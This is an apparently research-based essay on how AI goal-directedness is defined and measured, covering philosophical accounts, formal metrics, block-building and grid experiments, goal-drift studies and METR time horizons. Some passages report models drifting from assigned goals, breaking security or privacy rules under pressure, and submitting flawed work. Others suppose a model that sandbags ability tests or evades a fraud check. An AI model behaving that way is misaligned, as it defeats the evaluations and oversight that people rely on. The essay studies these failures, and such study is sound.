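A chess player can't calculate what the engine's circuits will do, but can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Someone who has never seen the booking model's weights can predict that it will skip the €1,200 hotel and look for another flight if the first sells out. Physics already predicts what the stone will do, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. Dennett makes this point about a lectern, which one could describe as wanting above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The lectern does stay put, but everybody already knew it would and made up the desire to fit.

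Dennett grants the thermostat half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, then qualifies this. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it makes its states concern heat. He imagines adding an eye that spots shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes more sense of the claim that it has beliefs about the room it heats.

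*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* uses what it calls a unity condition to distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers all of those behaviours and nothing else. They are linked by the animal's expectation that they will bring food. A thermostat does only one thing, and one simple mechanism explains it.

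Dennett argues that attributing goals captures something real, which even an observer who knew every physical detail would miss without it. Martians who could track every particle on Wall Street would never need to mention what a stockbroker wants. But a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. A Martian who predicts each version separately has not noticed that they are the same order. People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

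This answer works well for brokers but is less helpful for AI. Ngo (2020) points out in *AGI safety from first principles* that the stance works only if the observer already has some idea what goals a system is likely to have. People have some idea of the goals of other people and most animals, but the likely goals of a neural network with a trillion weights are what safety researchers want to find out. The booking model looks easy to predict because its user wrote the goal down.

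### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

A third definition can be applied without a prior idea of what the system is trying to achieve. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Wanting in this sense implies nothing about the AI's feelings or internal workings.

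He illustrates this with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself into the wall, people would reasonably start to talk about its goals. A chess engine already does something similar, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

The stone reaches the ground from any height, but any ledge will stop it. A thermostat can keep a room warm when a window is open, but not when the fuel tank is empty. The booking model faces a sold-out flight, a website that crashes and a bank that declines the card, and each obstacle it gets past is further evidence of wanting. The boundary is blurred, since a river also reaches the sea from many starting points and flows around most rocks. Soares accepts this and treats wanting as a matter of degree. He also claims that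 systems can't become good at long tasks without wanting, but the definition doesn't depend on that claim.

In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues mirrored each grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on how well the language model moved. Larger grids and extra walls did make it less accurate, but this may be because the route was harder to work out, rather than because the model was less goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues have proposed a measure of goal-directedness that adjusts for ability.

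The tester's choice of obstacles also matters. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches through the continuations, and the other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. They play identically, so an ordinary game can't reveal the difference. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program plays the new game perfectly, while the lookup program keeps making lines of three and loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that people attribute a goal to a system in order to predict what it will do in circumstances it hasn't met.

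### What happens when the outcome loses its value

Psychologists had turned this idea into an experiment decades earlier. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported on rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. With the lever removed, the researchers fed the rats pellets and then gave them an injection that made them ill, which put them off the pellets. They then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced pellets.

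The test has to leave out the pellets, because if pressing still produced them, the rats could learn from fresh experience that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, a rat that presses less must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever brings pellets, and that pellets are no longer worth having. The rats did press less. But Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more practice pressed about as often as before, even though they no longer wanted the food.

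Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habit. The two look the same until the pellets lose their value, and a rat can move from one to the other without changing how it presses the lever.

A related test changes what an action leads to. In the 1980s, Wayne Hershberger set up a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as a chick ran towards it, and came closer when the chick ran away. Most of the chicks never learned to run away. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) cites Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson's argument that an animal's approach to food doesn't by itself show intention, and that only strict laboratory conditions can test for it. A thermostat fails in the same way as the chicks, because if an electrician wires it to a cooler by mistake, it will keep cooling a cold room.

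A chess engine that uses search would pass a version of the devaluation test. If someone reverses the sign of the score it gives each result, it will search for ways to lose, without any retraining. A network that has only learned which moves tend to win would need retraining to do the same.

The test for the booking model would be to forward it an email halfway through the job saying that the conference is cancelled. If the model stops or asks whether to go on, it is responding to the value of the trip, but if it books the hotel anyway, it is behaving like the well-practised rat.

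Arghal and colleagues did something fairly close to this. On some grids, the language model had to pick up a key to open a door that blocked its way, and it did so every time. On others there was no door, so the key was useless, and the model picked it up in 17% of runs. On those grids, 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. On a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs on that grid, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key.

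So the model's behaviour depended mostly on what the key was useful for, but it also noticeably favoured keys regardless of their use. This wasn't a full devaluation test, because the researchers did not train the model to collect keys and then take away their value. Whatever habit it had came from earlier training, perhaps from text in which keys nearly always matter.

### Ngo's six criteria

All of these definitions judge a system from the outside. Ngo thinks this can't be enough, because a system with limited ability may pursue a goal without taking the best actions for it, and its behaviour alone may not reveal the goal. He also distinguishes between the objective that designers use to select a system and any goal the system itself has. For example, a program could be very good at making money on the stock market without understanding what money does in the world.

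A well-known definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues does look inside. It counts a system as an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. Ngo calls this a promising start but doubts that anyone can say what a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also fails to separate a planner from a training algorithm such as gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps and has no plans. He proposes six criteria instead:

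- **Self-awareness.** The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour has effects. The booking model needs to know that its own click will spend the money. A model trained on abstract third-person data might describe the world in great detail and leave itself out.
- **Planning.** It considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism.** It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since they also keep to rules such as not lying.
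- **Scale.** Its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence.** All of it works towards the one plan that it judges best. People lack coherence when they are in two minds about something.
- **Flexibility.** It changes its plan when circumstances change.

Each of these is a spectrum, and a system can be high on one and low on another. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers round traffic jams. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. By the same standards, a chess engine plans extremely well, but it has no self-awareness and its goal doesn't extend beyond the board. The booking model might rank fairly high on everything except scale, since its task covers one person, three days and €900.

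The list explains why one system seems more like an agent than another, but not how to measure any of the six. Ngo calls it an imprecise and incomplete starting point.

### A formula for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its decisions well by assuming it optimises that function.

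This requires a prediction of what a system with the goal would do, including a system that isn't very good at reaching it. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, the method takes the policy that achieves exactly that much while being as random as possible in every other respect. This is the maximum entropy policy for that level of success, and it builds in no assumptions except how well the system does. Call the set of all these policies M. The score for a system with policy π is then:

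MEG(π) = max over π′ in M of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options in each decision, and E_π is the average over what the system does. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts a decision, and the second measures how well random guessing would predict it.

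In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

1. With a single decision, each policy in M chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). A β of zero means random choice, and a larger β means more reliable pursuit of the cheese.
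2. The best match for this mouse has β = log 2. That gives the two directions weights of 2 and ½, so it goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8.
3. The average log-probability that this policy gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Blind guessing gives log ½ = −0.69.
5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The same calculation for other mice gives:

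| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last two rows may look odd because a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The scores match because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

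The score has three proven properties. First, it doesn't change if every utility is multiplied by the same nonzero number or if a constant is added to all of them. Second, random choice scores zero, and a uniquely optimal policy gets the maximum, which is the sum of log n over all decisions. Third, a system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence, because every policy then earns the same utility and M contains only the purely random policy, which predicts no better than guessing.

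The score's maximum grows with the number of decisions, so the score is best understood as an amount of evidence. One correct turn in a corridor is weak evidence that a mouse is after cheese, while twenty correct turns in a maze are much stronger evidence.

The method avoids the triviality result by scoring the mouse on where it ends up, not on the moves it makes. If the utility function could depend on the moves, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. For the booking model, a tester would have to use an outcome in the world, such as whether a valid booking exists by midnight.

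The formula works well for the stone but less well for some of the other four cases. The stone has only one option at each moment, so its maximum score is log 1, which is zero. But a thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision, the same as a perfect mouse, because the formula doesn't reward complexity. And while the rat still likes pellets, it gets the same score whether it presses from habit or for the pellets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score reflects only the conditions in which they observe a system, and suggest that measuring it after deliberate changes might separate true goals from spurious ones. The devaluation test makes this kind of change.

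### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measurement of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their arguments start from the same mouse:

- **The missing cheese.** If there is no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is doing as well as possible. Any system would then be goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence.
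- **The cheese-craving stone.** Put a stone in place of the mouse. It can't move, so once again its best behaviour and random behaviour are the same.
- **The black hole.** Replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Now the mouse can move, but its choice makes no difference to the result.

The formula handles all three cases. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the proof about outcomes beyond a system's influence may already cover the stone, and say that the answer for the black hole depends on how one models the situation. But the proof requires only that every policy earn the same utility. This is true of the black hole as long as utility depends on where the mouse ends up, so the black hole's score is zero.

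MacDermott and colleagues add that when there is no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is technically equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is only a minor problem if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse in an empty corridor may want cheese very much, but its movements there don't show whether it does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

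The formula doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. We could also ask whether cream cheese would do, or whether the mouse would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. The same problem arises with the booking model. Its goal might be a trip within the budget, the cheapest possible trip, or a thank-you message from the user, and on most days all three lead to the same booking.

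A tester who has to pick the variables has already answered part of the question. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues suggests that the formula may also favour narrow descriptions. They gave a simulated agent on a windy clifftop a goal area of one to four squares. Its score for reaching the area fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, because more policies reach a larger area by luck. But when the researchers had the method search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so a narrower goal than the real one described its behaviour better.

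An experiment can distinguish between any two descriptions of a system's goal that predict different behavior. For example, one could offer the mouse cream cheese, or offer the booking model a cheap flight that its user would hate. Because there is always another pair to test, experiments can narrow down the goal but never fully determine it.

Other agents cause a further difficulty. If two mice can watch each other, what each should do depends on what the other will do, so the diagram of causes contains a loop. Methods for such cases exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Real tasks involve many other agents, such as other travellers booking flights to Lisbon for the same week.

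Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system wouldn't help identify its goal, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that raw weights can be hard to interpret, but it is weak evidence against other ways of looking inside. Bush and colleagues had more success using a network's activity during play, which is much more informative than its weights.

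The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rajcic and Søgaard say that a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Both positions fit Dennett's reply to the Martians, since people choose the description but how well it predicts depends on the facts. A tester can't report that a system is goal-directed without specifying the goal and the conditions.

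### Clean goals, messy goals and how far they reach

Systems that score highly towards the same clearly described goal could still work very differently inside. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls goal-directedness "clean" if the goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that the same knowledge and planning would serve a different goal if the original were replaced. Goal-directedness is "messy" if it comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, with no clear line between the system's goals, beliefs and abilities.

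Carlsmith gives the example of two men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work itself. They are equally strong and clever, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion slows him down however hard he tries. If Bob's goals and abilities were cleanly separate, his compassion wouldn't affect how well he could do the job.

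Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle. Most people can reason through a task they have never seen before, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. Explicit reasoning works better in varied surroundings, while rules of thumb work better when speed matters and the setting is familiar. A bond trader with good instincts can beat one who reasons through every trade, but loses that advantage if both switch to cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects that even somewhat superhuman AI may stay partly messy.

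The booking model seems to be a mixture too. Changing "Lisbon" to "Oslo" in its instructions makes the same machinery book a trip to Oslo, which looks clean, while the other language model's pull towards useless keys looks messy.

Messiness makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. An observer can use a clean goal to work out what a system will do in a new situation, but a messy system might do something that no single goal would explain. Messiness also doesn't make a system safe, since people are messy and some of them seek power. Carlsmith lists confusion about messiness, and especially too much reliance on the idea of a perfect utility maximiser, among the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment could be substantially wrong.

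The strength and reach of the booking model's goal matter much more to the person whose card it is using than whether it has a goal at all. A model with a strong goal might find a way around a sold-out flight, which is useful, but it might also find a way around the bank's fraud check, which is alarming. A goal can cover one booking or everything in the user's calendar, and it can end tonight or last for years. Ngo argues that whether power would help a model achieve its goal depends largely on the goal's reach. A model whose only goal is to complete tonight's booking has little use for extra money or influence, but one whose goal is for its user to travel well over the next twenty years could use a lot of both.

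Short tests can reveal something about long-term goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the system's goal-directedness score for the earlier state is at least as high as its score for the later outcome. A system working towards something next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards something tomorrow, which a tester can check without waiting the week. But a high score on the short test doesn't show that the system has a longer-term goal. A model that saves money tonight may have no goal beyond tonight's budget, or it may be saving for something much later, and the test would give the same score in both cases.

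## Measuring whether a system uses its abilities toward a goal

Suppose the booking model returns a €950 trip when an €850 trip was available. The user pays €950 whether the model missed the cheaper trip because it can't operate the airline's calendar or could have found it easily but stopped after the first page of results.

If a model misses cheap flights because it lacks the ability to find them, it will keep missing them until somebody improves the model or its tools. But if it has the ability and doesn't use it, different instructions alone might improve its results a lot, and a tester who looked only at the price of the flights would have underestimated what it can do.

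A low success rate doesn't show whether a system lacks an ability or isn't using it toward the goal. Similarly, a mouse tested in a corridor can score equally low because it has a poor sense of smell or because it has little interest in cheese.

### A scale from random behaviour to full use of ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

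GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

All three terms are average results on the same task, where higher is better. "Actual" is what the model achieves, and "random" is what it would achieve by choosing every action at random. "Full use" is the best result that any policy with the model's measured abilities could achieve. A model that performs at chance level scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1.

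In an invented example, a random choice of flights and hotels costs €1,100 on average. Separate tests of the booking model's skills suggest that it could get the price down to €850 if it used all those skills, but it pays €950. Since lower prices are better, the result is minus the price, and the score is (−950 + 1,100) / (−850 + 1,100) = 150 / 250 = 0.6. The table adds three more invented models.

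| Invented model | Price with full use of ability | Actual price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able but hasty | €850 | €950 | 0.6 |
| Less able but thorough | €1,000 | €1,000 | 1 |
| Better than its skill tests suggested | €850 | €800 | 1.2 |
| Worse than random choice | €850 | €1,200 | −0.4 |

The thorough model costs its user €50 more than the hasty one but scores higher, because it is already using all of its ability. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated the model's ability.

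Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a comparison with ability could in theory handle their example of a stone that craves cheese. In this formula, though, the stone's score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

### Building towers from blocks

"Full use" is the difficult term to estimate. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into parts, tested each model on the parts alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had alone.

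The tasks involve imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, which the model handles through text commands. Each measurement of a block has a random error, typically about 10% of the height. The model can measure a block any number of times, and the instructions include a note that repeated measurements help. For example, if two blocks are 9 and 10 cm high, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 1%.

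There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering.** Measure the blocks, then build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** Solve the same puzzle and also build the towers. The environment replaces an action with a random one 20% of the time, and 20% of the time it adds a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
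- **Combined.** Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

For information gathering, the simulation works like this:

1. The researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its error. They repeat this many times.
2. They take the true heights of the blocks in a tower task and add an error from that record to each one.
3. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and note how high a tower they would really make.
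4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The average is the result for a model that measures as carefully in the tower task as it does when measuring is its only job.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 3, 4 and 5 blocks and 30 runs per setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the information-gathering and combined tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance.

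The models often fell short because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. For most models this wasn't reasonable, because they didn't build the best towers. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each one several times, but it went ahead anyway and built a poor tower. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high.

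The score also separated models that success alone would have grouped together. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers about as well during the task as they did in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was all they had to do, but they did no better than the others in the full task, so their scores were lower.

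Everitt and colleagues also found that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar in a test where a 15-block tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern. This suggests that a model's tendency to use its abilities is fairly stable, at least across tasks that involve blocks.

Encouragement made only a modest difference. The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in some runs and that its answer didn't matter in others. The model did better when encouraged and worse when told its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks, but even with encouragement it did much worse than its measured abilities would allow.

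### Other explanations for the gap

A long task fills the model's input with text, which can make a model less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time without clearing the earlier text. They generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.)

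Combining skills may itself be a skill, and this is harder to rule out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents often get most individual steps right and still fail the whole task. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, such a failure would count as a lack of goal-directedness even if the agent was trying as hard as it could. Their logs show that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Measuring a block again takes no skill that the model hadn't already used, so the missing measurements are better evidence than a badly built tower that the model wasn't pursuing the goal.

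Newer agents show similar behaviour in more realistic work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long computer tasks, finds that agents sometimes notice a problem but submit their work without fixing it. The agent might not be pursuing the goal, or it might have lost track of the problem over hundreds of steps. The benchmark doesn't test the parts of each task separately, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

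The estimate of ability also depends on how hard the model tries. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, its "full use" result is too low and its score too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. This is plausible, but a score of 1 still shows only that the model tried as hard in the large task as in the small ones.

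Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on later models. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The best of the other models already scored close to 1, so today's models might well reach the top of the scale on towers of five blocks, but we could infer little from that about tasks that take days.

The nearest recent evidence comes from records of real agent runs. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labelled each step in 27,803 runs by 80 models and looked for habits that persisted across tasks after adjusting for the scaffold. One was "planfulness", which was higher in newer models and in models that succeeded more often. But this measure doesn't separate ability from goal-directedness, since a model may plan more openly because it is more able, because it is more intent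 on the goal, or because its training rewarded that style of writing. The models' answers to personality questionnaires had an average correlation of only 0.11 with their behaviour, so questionnaires aren't a good substitute for observing agent runs.

### Wrong about the world or not trying

To judge whether a system is pursuing a goal, one has to know what it takes to be true. A man who walks to the wrong railway platform may still be trying to catch his train if he thinks it leaves from there. Arghal and colleagues tried to account for this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in the grid experiments that also included the useless keys.

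The model was given the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time, so it didn't need to explore. The researchers calculated the shortest routes and measured what share of its moves followed one. The share was 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. It was 100% on grids without inner walls and 66.6% in mazes. These figures alone don't show whether the model strayed because it lacked the ability to find a shortest route or because it didn't use that ability to pursue the goal.

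The researchers then trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity what was in each square. On grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe was only 39.1% accurate, but a small neural network reached 75.7%. The resulting maps were blurry but placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average. They often missed walls.

Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. In those cases the model acted as if the decoded map were accurate, so its mistakes are poor evidence that it wasn't pursuing the goal.

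The 57.9% is probably an overestimate. In open parts of a grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The maps are also an incomplete record of what the model knew. Averaged across grid sizes, about 87% of its moves were right on the real grid but only 82.5% on the decoded one, which would be odd if the model were following the decoded map. The share of errors that the map could explain was lowest in mazes (37.4%), where the model made the most errors.

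The decoded plans were short. Just before the model answered, a classifier could predict its next move 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before the model started reasoning. The best classifier got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance, so the model's activity contained some information about later moves, but not much that the classifier could recover.

There is also little evidence that GPT-OSS-20B used these maps and plans. When Arghal and colleagues changed its activity at single layers, in the positions that their classifiers had read, its moves stayed the same. To change its moves, they had to alter every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could redirect their Sokoban player by editing its plan.

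The model's tendency to move towards useless keys avoids some of these problems, because the model solved every grid where it needed the key, so its ability isn't in doubt. When one of two equal routes had a key on it, the model succeeded 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% without the key, but that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the model preferred the key is stronger than the evidence that this preference lowered its success rate.

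### Goals that weaken during a long run

An agent may gradually deviate from its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this by having models manage an invented investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Stocks that served one goal were bad for the other. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails and news stories that argued for the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

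The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks falls under pressure. If that share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. With a prompt that only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other one, greatly reduced the drift. The effect was larger than that of encouragement on the block builders, perhaps because the added wording made the goal clearer instead of just encouraging more effort.

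Models had more trouble in another version, where they had to make money first and then switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of making money, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64. Models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they shouldn't have.

Arike and colleagues tried to find out why the models drifted. When they replaced the history of the first phase with one meaningless symbol repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of those replies. The models seem to have been copying their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.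 The models that Sinha and colleagues tested similarly made more mistakes after seeing a history full of mistakes.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models. Under pressure alone, all of them stayed at almost zero drift for 30 quarters. But the researchers also had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, changed the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, and had a user directly contradict the system prompt. The results for four of the models were:

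| Model | Takes over from a model that has drifted | System prompt changes the goal | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the assigned goal | Switches | Follows the system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | Continues the drift | Switches | Mostly follows the user |
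| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | Drifts somewhat | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |

Apart from GPT-5.1, these models don't have one general tendency to stick to an assigned goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapts to a new system prompt but also carries on another model's mistake. The consistent ranking that Everitt and colleagues found may therefore hold only among similar tasks. GPT-5.1 is also the model that Zhao and colleagues rate lowest for planfulness, so visible planning is a poor guide to whether a model will keep to its goal. (OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, which may make them look less planful than they are.)

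Some of the measured drift came from confusion about the budget. GPT-5 mini fell short of the goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but consistently reached it when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Menon and colleagues also tested a hospital queue, where models were assigned to put insured patients first but were pressured to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered better there than in the trading test, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

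### Drift that depends on the goal

If models drifted only because they forgot or copied, they should drift about as much from one starting goal as from another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this by running each conflict in both directions. They gave a coding agent 12 programming requests in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code argued for the opposite value. The researchers ran each setting ten times.

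When a rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for the sake of speed, the model followed it at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. It rarely broke the rule when the rule required the check and comments favoured speed. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy and hardly ever away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 mostly drifted away from privacy, and sometimes stopped anonymising users' data when comments described the full records as more useful.

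Even here, ability and pursuit are hard to separate. The main test searched the code for certain text, so it counted a violation whether the agent had rejected the rule or failed to apply it. A second check, which used another language model to look for deliberate violations, classified GPT-5 mini's violations of the speed rule as deliberate. But some agents also broke a rule about passwords when there were no comments arguing against it. The second check didn't classify those violations as deliberate, so they may have been mistakes.

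*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two other causes that a single drift score combines. The goal may be missing from the text the agent is working from, or it may be there but the agent connects it to the wrong object. For instance, a trading agent might no longer have the instruction to cut emissions, or it might have the instruction but mix up which companies pollute. Repeating the goal would help in the first case but might not help in the second.

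Researchers also have no agreed standard for what counts as drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives. Its commander may want exactly that, whereas an agent that faithfully follows a misreading of its orders has drifted. The trading test avoids this problem because one choice is clearly right in every quarter, which is seldom true of real work.

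### When nobody knows the goal

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote down the goal before they started, so they could define a good result, test the relevant skills and measure how far the model fell short. Such experiments can show that a model sometimes doesn't use an ability it has, and can identify pressures that pull it away from its instructions. Everitt and colleagues and Arike and colleagues both note that they tested only goals given in the prompt.

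A model may also have goals from training, and the formula can't detect them because the tester must first choose a result to score. The hasty booking model scores 0.6 for saving money. If its training had taught it to finish in as few clicks as possible, it might score 1 for minimizing clicks, but a tester who never thought of clicks would conclude that it wasn't very goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues mention that training a model to keep its answers short could work against careful measurement in this way.

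A high score is ambiguous too, because different goals can lead to the same booking. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with unwanted goals might behave well, or fail a safety test, because doing so serves those goals. Such a system could also distort the estimate of its ability. If the hasty model deliberately did poorly in the separate tests, and the tester concluded that €950 was the best it could do, its €950 trip would score 1.

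Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour. In principle, experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new situations, and if the tester can put it in any situation they choose. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Looking inside the model could help, but they used their own classifiers to look for a goal square whose position they already knew.

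Testing a conflict between two values in both directions can reveal a preference that nobody assigned. Nobody had told GPT-5 mini to prefer security to speed, and its preference became visible only because the researchers told it to prefer speed to security. However, they tested three pairs of values, so the results could not show a preference that affected none of those choices.

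## Measuring how long a task an AI can finish alone

The block-building experiments could separate what a model can do from what it does because each task divided neatly into small parts. A day of software work doesn't divide that way, so for work on that scale researchers mostly rely on a cruder measure, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

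### From timing people to fitting a curve

The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths, each with a program that scores the result. METR started with 170. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.
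2. Time skilled people on the tasks. They know the field but haven't worked on the project before. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is one hour.
3. Run each model on each task several times, in a scaffold and without human help, and record whether it succeeds. The time that the model takes doesn't count.
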